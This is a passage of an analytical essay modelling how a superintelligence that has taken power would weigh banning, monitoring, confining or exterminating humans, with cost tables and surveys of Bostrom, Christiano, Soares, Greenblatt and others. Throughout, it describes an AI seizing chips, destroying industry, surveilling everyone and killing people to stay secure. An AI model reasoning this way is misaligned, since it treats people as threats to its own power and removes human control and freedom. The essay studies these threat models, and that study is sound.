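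The AI could also draw the category more narrowly. Suppose that making a longer rule would add 11 to the AI's losses, and that the rule would exempt 900,000 activities that were clearly no danger to the AI. It could then ban or check the remaining 100,000, which include the dangerous one. The table shows the AI's total losses.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.0005 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the whole category | 1 | 501 | 10,001 |
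| Check every activity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exempt 900,000 and ban the rest | 11 | 61 | 1,011 |
| Exempt 900,000 and check the rest | 111 | 111 | 111 |

If c is zero, the AI makes the short rule and bans everything. If c is 0.0005, checking still isn't worthwhile, but the AI does better with the longer rule, which allows nine-tenths of the category. The longer rule is better than the short one whenever c is more than about 0.000011, roughly a ninetieth of the cost of a check. So a value of c far too small to make the AI check anything could still make its bans much narrower.

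That depends on how sure the AI is about the exemptions. If the 900,000 might include a threat, L matters again. With L at a million and c at 0.0005, the longer ban saves the AI 440, so it would stop being worthwhile if the chance that it let a threat through were more than about one in 2,300.

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as "no portable heaters", fixes in advance what people may do. A standard, such as "nothing that creates an unreasonable risk of fire", leaves a judge or warden to decide afterwards what it covers. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, concludes that rules usually cost more to create, while standards usually cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Lawmakers create a rule once, but courts have to apply a standard in every case. The advantage of a rule therefore grows with the number of cases,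 and a custodian AI might be ruling on everything that a whole population did.

Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily work out how it applies to them. A hobbyist told to build no computers would know what was forbidden, whereas one told to build nothing that might endanger the AI would have to guess what a superintelligence would consider dangerous. The AI would also find the ban on computers easier to enforce, because it would only have to recognise a computer, not judge what the computer was for. Nobody could get round the ban by disguising a computer's purpose, though someone might still try to hide the computer.

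The figure of 1 for the short rule leaves out the work of looking for violations. If recognising a forbidden activity took a tenth as much work as evaluating it, and the AI had to look at all one million activities, the total for the ban would be 101 when c was zero, which is still about a tenth of the total for checking everything properly.

But a rule does not have to be simple. Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, and a detailed rule can exempt much of what a simple one would forbid. Human lawmakers must keep rules short enough for people to read. A superintelligence could write a rule with millions of exceptions and tell each person which ones applied to them, so it would need crude categories less than a parliament does. But a parliament usually has some reason to care when a rule forbids harmless things, because those things matter to the people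 it governs. The AI would write the exceptions only if c was large enough to justify the effort.

### Activities that the AI has not seen before

People would also do things the AI had never seen before, and it might observe a new activity perfectly without knowing where that activity would lead. For example, the AI could read every line of a mathematician's notebook, but whether a theorem in it would help somebody design a rival superintelligence forty years later would depend on what many other people did in the meantime.

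Some computer programs are hard to predict even when nobody else is involved. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop running. The AI could still analyse many programs, allow the ones it understood and forbid the rest.

A perfect monitor would eventually judge even hard-to-predict activities correctly, but it would need more time and resources to do so. Filming everything people did would not remove this need, because the AI would still have to work out what the footage meant. According to Torsell, Good treated the evidence that someone already has as a kind of record, and consulting that record as another observation, which is worth making if it takes negligible time and resources.

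A dangerous activity may do its harm while the AI is still reviewing it. Suppose the AI lets people carry on during the review, and a tenth of dangerous projects would do their damage in that time. For the home computer, with L at a million, this adds 1 to the average loss from checking, which is as much as the AI would lose by forbidding a harmless project outright. The AI can avoid most of this loss by suspending the project until the review is finished, but that amounts to banning it for as long as the review lasts.

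How long the suspension lasts depends on c, the AI's loss for each day that a harmless project stands idle. If c is positive, the AI has a reason to finish the review, provided that it would lose more from the delay than k, the resources the review takes. If c is zero, it gains nothing by finishing and saves k by not starting, so the project could stay suspended forever, although the AI had never found it dangerous and might think it almost certainly harmless. An AI with a small positive c might also wait if it expected reviews to take fewer resources later, but it would do the review once they did.

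Computer security engineers recommend a similar starting point, for reasons that partly carry over. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which dates from 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. The designers of a large system will inevitably give some parts too little thought, and it is safer if those parts stay locked. Mistakes are also easier to find, because a person who is wrongly refused access soon notices, while a system that wrongly grants access may seem to be working normally.

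A custodian AI has the same reasons to forbid whatever it has not yet considered. In an office, the engineers also want the system to check every request, and when it wrongly locks out an accountant, somebody fixes the mistake because the accountant has work to do. People under a custodian AI could complain just as much, but if c were zero, the AI would gain nothing by correcting its mistake. It might still allow things it had already cleared, such as choir practice, but a new medicine would start out forbidden. It would stay forbidden unless the benefit to the AI of letting people use it outweighed the effort of finding out whether it was safe.

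## The case for targeted restriction

People who expect targeted restriction assume that the AI would be far more capable than humans. Most of the arguments for this view come from a dispute about whether an AI would let people live at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expected guarding against people to be harder than removing them, partly because clever people would try to subvert the monitoring. A commenter replied that several superintelligent AI police for each person would use little compared with what the person's own body uses, let alone a trillionth of the AI's resources. The commenter also thought the AI would give up little by not confining people to the solar system or to a low level of technology. These points were about how little the AI would lose by letting people survive, but they also support targeted restriction.

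The police would require few extra resources because they could also serve as caretakers, running the place where people lived and controlling its technology, and because they would be copies of software and robots that the AI already used everywhere else. The evaluation cost, k, would then be only the extra effort of having these caretakers monitor what people did.

Another commenter estimated that the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann used about 20 watts. If an AI could run an equally capable mind on the same power, five such minds watching one person would together use roughly 100 watts, about as much as that person's body uses at rest. Superintelligent police might need more power, but a person also uses more once the total includes growing food and heating a home.

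With constant monitoring, the AI could also wait to see how people used a home computer, instead of deciding in advance whether it might ever help to build a rival. It could let the hobbyist solder, write programs and play games, and step in only if one of the programs started to look dangerous. The mathematician whose theorem might matter forty years later could publish it, and the police could stop anyone who tried to misuse it. This answers much of the worry about activities whose consequences are hard to predict, as long as the police can recognise the last step before the danger in time to prevent it.

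A custodian AI may not always have time to intervene. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) about human police who have to prevent mass destruction. Their chances depend on how long the act takes, how easy it is to see, and whether they can tell it apart from behaviour they want to allow. If building a rival AI took months and thousands of chips, the custodian could wait. If somebody could write one in an afternoon and it could copy itself within a second, the custodian would have more reason to take away people's computers.

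Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, gives a different reason to expect targeted restriction. Beings with greater sentience might draw finer moral distinctions, so a superintelligence would judge people by their own actions rather than those of their group or species. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it. The argument is also about an AI with moral beliefs. An AI indifferent to people's freedom could tell harmless hobbyists from dangerous ones and still see no reason to treat them differently.

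### Testing a one-in-a-billion risk

In the same discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. He did not derive either figure, so both are best treated as his sense of the scale. For comparison, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year.

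Whether an AI should accept such a risk depends on what it would lose in the one case in a billion. If it would lose everything in any serious incident, the risk is as bad as losing a billionth of everything for certain, and the AI should impose any restriction that removes the risk and loses it less than that. On Christiano's scale, a billionth is $100,000 a year, or about a thousandth of a cent for each of eight billion people. The AI would keep a blanket ban unless it valued what the ban took from each person at more than a thousandth of a cent a year.

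But Christiano was writing about serious inconvenience, which would usually be much less bad than losing everything. The table shows how the result changes with L. The last column gives the most that an AI as rich as humanity is now should be willing to lose each year to remove a one-in-a-billion risk completely. A ban that removed only half the risk would be worth half as much.

| What a serious incident loses the AI (L) | Average loss, as a share of everything | Most the AI should lose to avoid it, per year |
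|---|---|---|
| Everything | A billionth | $100,000 |
| A thousandth of everything | A trillionth | $100 |
| A millionth of everything | A thousandth of a trillionth | 10 cents |
| A billionth of everything | A millionth of a trillionth | A hundredth of a cent |

If L is a millionth of everything, an AI that valued all of humanity's harmless activities at even a dollar a year would do better to leave them alone than to ban them.

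Some serious incidents would be worse than others, however. If the AI lost a millionth of everything in 999 of 1,000 incidents and lost everything in the remaining one, its average loss would be slightly more than a thousandth, so the second row would apply. L therefore depends almost entirely on how often a missed threat would grow into a rival that the AI could not stop. An AI that had already spread to other stars would presumably lose less to a rival that started on Earth than would an AI whose machines were all still there.

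An AI that stood to lose everything could also add more police. In the first row, the remaining risk is a thousand times as bad for the AI as losing the trillionth that Christiano allows for preventing trouble. The AI should therefore keep adding police as long as each addition reduces its expected loss by more than the addition uses up. The AI would prefer this to a blanket ban if c were high enough. But if c were zero and the ban took no effort to enforce, it would prefer the ban even in the last row.

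Christiano argued that the AI has so little to gain or lose either way that even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would outweigh the resources involved. The same is true of their freedom, and the AI might have a preference against it if, for instance, it liked people to be predictable. Policing people would take few of the AI's resources, which makes targeted restriction easy but does not give the AI a motive to choose it.

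### Bostrom's universal surveillance

Bostrom examined the choice between narrow and crude restrictions by human governments. He imagined a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it had shut out would work out why. It might instead try to remove all glass, metal or sources of electricity. Bostrom thought that people could not realistically give up metal, and that pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time after a ban. To enforce such bans, the government would need informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

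A blanket ban does not save a government the work of watching people if it has to watch them to enforce the ban. If a custodian AI also had to watch everyone to enforce its bans, it would already have the footage, and judging each activity would take less extra effort than it first appears, which favours targeted restriction.

Bostrom's alternative is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Only people who ignore repeated warnings face arrest or some other penalty.

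Checking in stages like this would keep the average k low, because only the software would check most activities. Suppose the software uses 0.0001 units on each activity, an officer uses 0.01 on one activity in a thousand, and an inspector uses 1 on one in 100,000. The average k is then 0.00012, and the software accounts for most of it. But a threat that the software misses never reaches the officer, so the AI would save effort this way only if the software rarely missed one.

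Bostrom calculated that tagging everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global GDP, at about $140 per person per year. More recent figures suggest that this is realistic. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that AI could process a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for $30 billion a year, or $300 per camera. He expects the price to fall tenfold each year. His estimate excludes the cost of the cameras, and a frame every ten seconds is much less than the continuous video and sound in Bostrom's proposal. Still, if AI that people can already buy can do this much, a superintelligence should find universal surveillance easy.

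Bostrom thought that a government without universal monitoring might resort to cruder measures, such as jailing anyone who seemed more than 1% likely to try to destroy a city. He expected that after losing a few cities, the public might well support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. His notes suggest narrower versions of both jailing and monitoring. Instead of jailing these suspects, the government could merely keep them away from dangerous equipment and materials, or it could require only them to wear the tags.

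Under the threshold rule, jailing people who have a 1% chance of being plotters is right if missing a plotter is 99 times as bad as jailing an innocent person. That ratio is low when a plotter might destroy a city, so even this frightened public would be giving innocent people considerable weight. A custodian AI with an L/c of a million would jail people who had about a one-in-a-million chance of being plotters. Bostrom's government wants to avoid harming innocent people, so it would have a reason to replace prisons with tags as soon as the tags worked. A custodian AI would have that reason only if c were greater than k.

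Better surveillance would also make broad bans easier to enforce. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) compares AI enforcement with speed cameras that could apply any rule and fine people immediately. A custodian AI could use the same cameras to find the one dangerous computer or to make sure nobody had a computer. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone strongly opposes, but he warned that despots could use the same system to protect themselves from rebellion.

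### How long people stay dangerous

Christiano's figures apply to a moderately advanced civilisation that is safely in charge. An AI that had only just taken over might be much less secure. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers a takeover in which the AI lacks total dominance and people still threaten it at least slightly. Such an AI might improve its chances of keeping power by killing most people. Christiano likewise thought that a weak AI might struggle to ensure that people were no threat unless it killed them. If it had some reason to keep people alive, it might use crude bans instead.

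An AI that ruled over people would probably lack the means to restrict them more precisely. Bostrom thought people would need many years to build a reliable system of universal surveillance, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave them only hours or days to respond. An AI would build faster, but in its first weeks it might have to close every chip factory and data centre because it could not yet monitor everyone who used them. If it were also fighting other AIs, it could spare even less for monitoring. Christiano pointed out that moving a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of the world's resources, even if society as a whole gained almost nothing.

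As the AI became more secure, it would have less reason to ban things. Suppose that just after the takeover L is 1,000,000, k is 0.5, and the AI's checks miss a tenth of threats. Checking a home computer that has one chance in 100,000 of being dangerous then loses the AI 1.5 on average. Years later, L has fallen to 10,000 and k to 0.001, and the checks miss only one threat in a thousand, so checking the same computer loses the AI 0.0011 on average. If c were 1, the AI would ban the computer at first and later switch to checking it, but if c were 0.0001, it would keep the ban.

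Any estimate of how long the insecure period would last is a guess. One commenter on Soares's post expected AI to go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in less than six months, and expected advanced technologies such as nanotechnology to take closer to one year than ten. If so, the AI would be vulnerable for perhaps a year or two and secure for the rest of its rule. Whether the early rules lasted would then matter much more to people than how harsh they were at first.

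An AI that lost nothing from false alarms would gain nothing by reviewing those rules, but it might stop enforcing them because enforcement uses resources. Suppose it uses 0.01 units to prevent each home computer. Allowing one would lose the AI 10 units on average when L is 1,000,000 and 0.1 when L is 10,000, so enforcement is worthwhile in both cases. The AI would do better to stop only if L fell below 1,000. People would then get their computers back because the danger was no longer worth preventing, even though the AI still placed no value on their having them.

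L may never fall that far for a rival superintelligence, and enforcement would probably take fewer resources as the AI's technology improved. Some bans would also need hardly any enforcement. If the AI had dismantled all the chip factories, people would have no computers even when nobody was watching, and the AI would have to let them rebuild a whole industry before they could have computers again. An AI with even a small positive c would have a reason to lock the factories instead, so that it could reopen them easily once it had enough police.

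### What being left alone is worth

Even if the AI relaxed its rules and its police stopped only one act in a million, some philosophers would still deny that the people under it were free. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) starts from this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

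He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Its power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they see them. Being left alone is not enough to make people free, because whoever leaves them alone today could choose to interfere tomorrow.

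In Sparrow's view, a government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them if it has to justify itself to them and they can overthrow it when they are not convinced. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would dominate them even if it only ever acted in their interests. To avoid dominating them, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, not just guaranteed never to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

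*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) similarly concludes that people can reform an institution that dominates them by restructuring its oversight, narrowing its powers or replacing its officials, but that none of these remedies addresses the cause when the domination comes from a huge gap in ability.

Sparrow's argument about friendly AI applies even more clearly to a custodian AI that is indifferent to freedom, because such an AI might leave people alone only while it gained nothing by interfering. Sparrow also expects people to try to please their rulers and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how those rulers might react. Bostrom similarly thought that people who believed everything they did was recorded might become guarded and conventional. Under targeted restriction, then, people might avoid more than the AI prohibited. A chemist who did not know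 exactly what the police would stop might stay away from whole areas of chemistry that the AI would have allowed.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, because God could interfere in anybody's choices and nobody could overthrow God. Anyone who would still like God to exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want to be completely free.

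Luck imagines a future in which people are so attached to luxury that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten it, and a friendly AI stops them. This seems better than a future in which the AI could never act against people's interests and the attack went ahead. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while something wiser can still stop them for the right reasons. But this defends only a ruler that tries to give people as much freedom as possible, so it offers little reassurance to people ruled by an AI that is indifferent to freedom.

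A different reply relies on negative liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described as the absence of restraints on action. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for the republican theory but also cites philosophers who instead define freedom as non-interference. By their standard, a person whom the AI stops once in a lifetime is almost completely free, while a person who is forbidden to own a computer, study chemistry or travel is much less free. Sparrow could agree that the first person has the better life and still deny that either of them is free.

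The republican theory does draw attention to how easily people could lose the freedom they had. Under targeted restriction, they could do most of what they wanted only as long as the AI considered their harmless activities worth the effort of checking. If the AI needed its police for something else, k would rise, and the AI might bring back blanket bans overnight, even though nobody had become more dangerous.

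## The objection that the argument leads to confinement or extinction

An AI that banned home computers would still leave people with soldering irons, libraries and contact with one another. These also carry some small risk, so an AI that lost nothing by forbidding harmless things would seem to have just as good a reason to take them away. It could go on until people lived in locked rooms, or until there were no people left. If the argument for broad bans leads to confinement or extinction, a society under such bans would be only a stage on the way there.

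### Five steps from targeted restriction to removal

Under targeted restriction, people keep nearly everything, and the AI has to monitor them closely. The remaining risk is that the AI misjudges a project or reacts too late.

Banning whole technologies, such as computers and the tools for making chips, removes the risk that the AI will misjudge a disguised project. But the AI also loses whatever it valued in the harmless uses of those technologies, and people still have the factories and skills to make the banned machines in secret.

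Destroying industry would also remove most of that risk, because a secret project would have to rebuild mines, power stations and factories before it could make a modern chip. But the AI would lose anything useful that people were producing. The world had about one billion inhabitants in 1800, when little of it had industrialised, so perhaps seven in every eight people now alive would die unless the AI fed them itself.

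Even without factories, people could teach their children mathematics, hide books and begin again. Confinement prevents this by keeping people in small groups under constant watch. But people in cells cannot farm, so the AI has to supply their food, heat and medicine.

Human extinction would end both the risk people pose to the AI and the need to maintain them. It would also be the hardest outcome to reverse, so an AI that might later have a use for living people would lose that option.

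The table gives made-up figures for what three AIs lose on average at each step. Each AI has an L of 1,000,000. The AI that wants people alive loses 50 if it removes them. The AI that wants to observe a human society loses 5 if it bans technologies, 20 if it destroys industry, and 50 if it confines or removes people. The figures leave out upkeep and assume that the AI prevents mass deaths before the last step.

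| Step | Chance that people build a rival | AI with no use for people | AI that wants people alive | AI that wants to observe a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted restriction | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban technologies | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Destroy industry | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Confine people | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
| Remove people | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

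The AI that has no use for people does best by removing them, and the one that wants them alive does best by confining them. The AI that wants to observe their society bans technologies but goes no further. If it valued the society twenty times as much, it would lose 110 by banning technologies, so it would prefer targeted restriction.

The AI's reason to take each further step depends on how much risk the previous one left. Banning technologies saves the AI 90 units, but destroying industry saves only another 9, and confining people less than 1. An AI that had already made itself nearly safe could therefore need only a fairly weak reason not to confine people. But if the earlier steps failed, for example because people easily evaded the ban on technologies, the AI would have almost as much reason to go further as it had at the start.

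Upkeep could also stop the AI from confining people. If housing and feeding them in confinement took over 0.9 units more than watching them on farms, an AI that only wanted them alive would leave them on the farms. But Van Belle thinks that keeping people well would take a negligible share of a sufficiently advanced AI's resources, so upkeep may not protect them for long.

An AI in a hurry to expand would have a reason to confine people even if they were harmless. In the discussion under his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than three years, and probably less than one, while moving everyone into shelters would probably take less than a month. Both delays are tiny compared with the AI's whole future, but an impatient AI would move people into shelters because that delay is shorter.

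### Soares's case for removal

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, including whether they live. He first argues that such an AI would kill them for resources, because it could use the energy in living things, and the sunlight they depend on, for something else. He then argues that it would have a reason to kill people even if they had nothing it wanted, because they could be a danger to it.

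People who have built one superintelligence could build another, so the AI would have to guard against a rival. It could try to make all its infrastructure robust against any newcomer, without knowing what the newcomer could do. Or it could monitor people everywhere and shut down each attempt, while they tried to subvert the monitoring. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than either.

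This comparison is between killing everyone and guarding people who still have most of their technology, but several replies proposed something in between. One commenter thought it would be easier still to destroy all human technological infrastructure. People have changed little biologically in 200,000 years, and the commenter did not expect eight billion people without technology to build a rival superintelligence soon. The commenter admitted that this might be just as bad for people, since most depend on global supply chains to survive.

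Another commenter thought the AI could simply seize all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. The commenter argued that a later AI would pose little threat to one that already held all the computing power, and that an AI would kill people purely for fear of a rival in only a narrow range of cases. A critic answered that people who had built one such AI could probably build a second, and that the AI would probably crush them if they were still trying.

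Seizing the chips would not be enough forever, because people could learn to make more, but it would make monitoring far easier than Soares supposed. The AI would have to watch for people building chip factories instead of working out what millions of programs might do. These factories are large, use a lot of power and need suppliers all over the world.

These replies show that removing technology could make the AI safe enough from people, but not that it would prefer this to removing the people. An AI that placed no value on people would still be slightly safer without them, and wouldn't have to feed or watch them. Soares considered a future in which humanity survived, confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". He thought it improbable, which makes sense for the AI he was describing. The replies matter more for a custodian AI, which has some reason to keep people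 alive.

In a different reply, a commenter questioned whether people could build anything worth fearing. The commenter argued that a superintelligence is much better than people at building superintelligences, so it should worry more about its own successors than about anything people might make. Someone objected that an AI can have more than one problem at a time, and the commenter answered that a rival built by people would matter only if AI abilities levelled off soon after passing the human level, so that the first AI could not pull far ahead. If the commenter is right, L falls as the AI improves, which weakens the case for every step after targeted restriction.

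### Why Levin expects few outcomes in between

Levin forecasts a 29% chance that a superintelligence would leave nobody alive, or only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people. If the AI destroyed industry and let people fend for themselves, the result would probably fall into the second, less likely category.

Besides expecting people to fight back, Levin argues that defences tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and drugs, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He expects a hostile superintelligence either to lose early or to overwhelm armies, hospitals, power grids and factories at once, after which nothing would prevent extermination. He also expects it to have far more destructive power than it would need. Within a few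 decades of Hiroshima, people had enough weapons to destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and Levin sees no clear reason why an AI could not gain the power to kill many more people than exist.

He thinks the AI would need an oddly balanced preference to kill billions as a by-product but leave the rest alive. It would have to care enough about people to take power without killing everyone, although that would probably be harder, but too little to mind killing billions by accident. He also sees few stable situations in which the survivors would cause so little trouble that the AI would let them live.

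Most of these reasons concern the fight for control, so they apply best to an AI that wins by force. An AI that took power with little fighting would not have to overwhelm hospitals and farms, and it could decide later what to do with people. But Levin's reasoning suggests that an AI would be unlikely to tolerate survivors who could still resist it, which makes targeted restriction implausible right after a war.

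Levin also doubts that the AI would be rational. He argues that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona, and that a more powerful AI might set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Comparing the losses at each step would not predict what such an AI would do.

### What each reason for keeping people implies about freedom

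An AI that wants nothing from people except that they stay alive has no reason not to confine them, except that it would then have to look after them. It may also have a reason to confine them, because free people can die in car crashes and climbing accidents, or kill each other. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine many ways an AI might care slightly about people. In one, it separates them so that they can't kill each other. In another, it decides that it can't spare much matter for them, digitises their brains and leaves them in a simulated world.

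The AI could restrict people even further by storing them as paused uploads. A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes pointed out that paused uploads take fewer resources than running ones, and that pausing people is effectively killing them if nobody is ever likely to restart them. Greenblatt agreed that uploads the AI never restarted would count as dead, but he expected that an AI would run some of them if it had any motive to, because doing so would take so few resources.

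Care for people's wishes would protect their freedom much better. Most people want to make their own choices, so an AI with this motive would have a reason not to forbid harmless ones. But it might have a strange idea of what people wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the destruction of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer them towards wishes it found more agreeable.

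If Anyone Builds It presents these as examples, not predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's other preferences to distort any slight care it had, much as people who want to conserve nature might still alter it to remove the most agonising parasites. An AI willing to alter people could make them harmless without confining them, by removing their wish to build anything dangerous. They might then feel free, but many would no longer be the people the AI had set out to preserve.

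A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was more hopeful, suggesting that AIs that learned their values from human culture might come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such AIs would not want to create people but would leave existing people alone. This would be a reason to restrict people only where they were dangerous, although the commenter allowed that humanity might get only a virtual world "in a tiny corner of existence".

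If the AI keeps people in order to trade with outsiders, their freedom depends on what the outsiders want. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give the most plausible story they know in which people live on after AI. The AI's probes meet distant aliens, who buy a copy of its records of Earth and run digital people for their own purposes. The AI needs only the records for this sale, so it has no reason to keep people alive in the meantime.

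Some buyers might want people to be treated better. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that anyone willing to pay extra for people to be alive rather than frozen would probably also care about their standard of living. The AI would then have to provide something better than a cell, at least if the buyers could check. Until it met them, it would have to guess what they would pay for, so it would have a reason to avoid harming people in ways it couldn't repair, but not a reason to let them do as they liked.

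Elon Musk proposed that his company xAI build a "maximally curious" AI, which would keep people alive because they are interesting. Scott Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might keep people in tanks and poke at them, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI interested in history could use preserved brains or a digital record instead of living people, and that an AI looking for fascinating minds could probably build better ones.

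Curiosity therefore protects freedom only if the AI wants to know what people do when they are free. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that people would remain "free-range" only if the AI wanted to know how they behave under practically no limitations and could not find out by simulating them. The commenter thought this goal too specific to expect without strong evidence.

An AI that did have this goal would spoil its own observations by confining people, but it could still ban whatever it wasn't studying. If it wanted to see how villages settle disputes, it could forbid home computers without losing data, but not village meetings. It would also need only enough villages to give reliable results, and it might lose interest.

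The AI might also keep people because it benefits from their work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) presents a model in which a selfish AI chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them. In one version, people cannot escape the AI and it is too strong for them to punish. They still avoid catastrophe if the AI is patient enough, because its strength gives it an "encompassing interest" in their affairs. Suppose the AI could seize 100 units at once and leave people with nothing, or collect 10 units at the end of every year forever. It would gain more by collecting each year if it discounted the future by less than 10% a year.

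An AI that lived off people's output would lose some of it by confining them or by forbidding the tools and exchanges that made them productive. It would have no such reason to allow their hobbies or politics. But a superintelligence would probably have little use for human labour. Van Belle argues that robots would do physical work more reliably and with fewer resources, and that an AI would not need people's intellectual work at all. People might be useful for a while after a takeover, before the AI had enough robots, but they would also be most dangerous to it then.

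### What could hold the AI at broad bans

The objection gives no support to those who expect targeted restriction. Confinement is a blanket ban on nearly everything people do, and an AI that removed people would be even further from checking their activities one by one. The objection does refute the idea that an AI could be indifferent to everything people do and still be expected to stop at banning dangerous technologies. If c were exactly zero for every harmless activity, only upkeep could give such an AI a reason not to confine people.

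But c need not be the same for every activity. An AI could place some small value on people farming, raising families or running a town, and none on their owning computers or studying chemistry. It would then have a reason not to lock people up, but no reason to check which computers were safe before banning them all. The argument for broad bans still holds for such an AI, because confining people would interfere more with the activities it values than taking away their computers would.

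## Whether restricting harmless activity costs the AI nothing

An AI that valued farming and family life but not home computers would ban the computers without checking them. This is its best choice only if it loses nothing, or almost nothing, by banning a harmless one. Even an AI with no interest in computers themselves could lose something, because people might produce less that it could use, or because it might care slightly about their disappointment. If it lost nothing in these ways, it would still have to enforce the ban, perhaps against people who had been harmless until the ban angered them.

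### Lost output

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson works out when a selfish AI would leave people productive. In his model, the AI wants zinc. People own zinc and produce more each year, and they cannot escape the AI or punish it.

The AI can buy the zinc, steal it or tax it. If it buys, it gains E every year. If it steals everything, it gains S in the first year, but people then have little reason to produce more, so it gains only a smaller amount, s, each year after that. If it taxes people, it takes a moderate amount, T, every year and leaves them enough to make production worthwhile. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E, so the AI never buys.

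Its choice between stealing and taxing depends on δ, the value it places now on one unit that it will receive next year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing forever is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.78. Thompson expects it to be patient enough to tax, because a digital AI has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a powerful AI more predatory.

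An AI that taxed people would have reasons to leave them some freedom. Like theft, a ban reduces later output, but it doesn't give the AI a large haul in the first year. For example, banning private workshops might reduce the yearly tax from 30 units to 27. Thompson thinks that even an AI that enslaved people would give them healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract. A taxing AI might also promise to limit how much it takes, such as by setting a fixed tax schedule, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of the proceeds. They would have little reason to believe the promise at first, since nobody could punish the AI for breaking it.

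Thompson's model leaves out the danger that matters most to a custodian AI, which is that people might build a rival. Suppose the AI would lose all its income if they did, and that banning an activity would permanently reduce its income from people by a tenth. If people supply half of its total income, the ban reduces that total by 5%, so the AI should allow the activity unless the chance that it leads to a rival is more than about 5%. If people supply only a billionth of its income, that limit falls to one in ten billion. The AI's patience doesn't change the limit if both losses would start at the same time, because greater patience increases both in the same proportion.

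The protection therefore depends on how much a superintelligence would need from people. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The AI might be better than people at mining zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia, which is faster at making both, needs 26 hours of labour, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that the workers will exist whatever happens. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived,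 but often not enough to pay for their hay. The principle also doesn't imply that people could produce more from a given amount of sunlight than a superintelligence could.

This is a strong objection to the idea that trade would keep people alive, but it applies less directly to a custodian AI, which feeds people for some reason other than trade. Suppose a person's upkeep takes 100 units a year and their work produces 5. An employer would dismiss them, but an AI that was going to feed them anyway would gain 5 by letting them work. But the work also uses materials, and if the AI's own machines could make 8 units from the same materials, the AI would lose 3 by leaving them to the person. Then c would be −3, and the AI would have a reason to forbid the work even if it knew the work was harmless.

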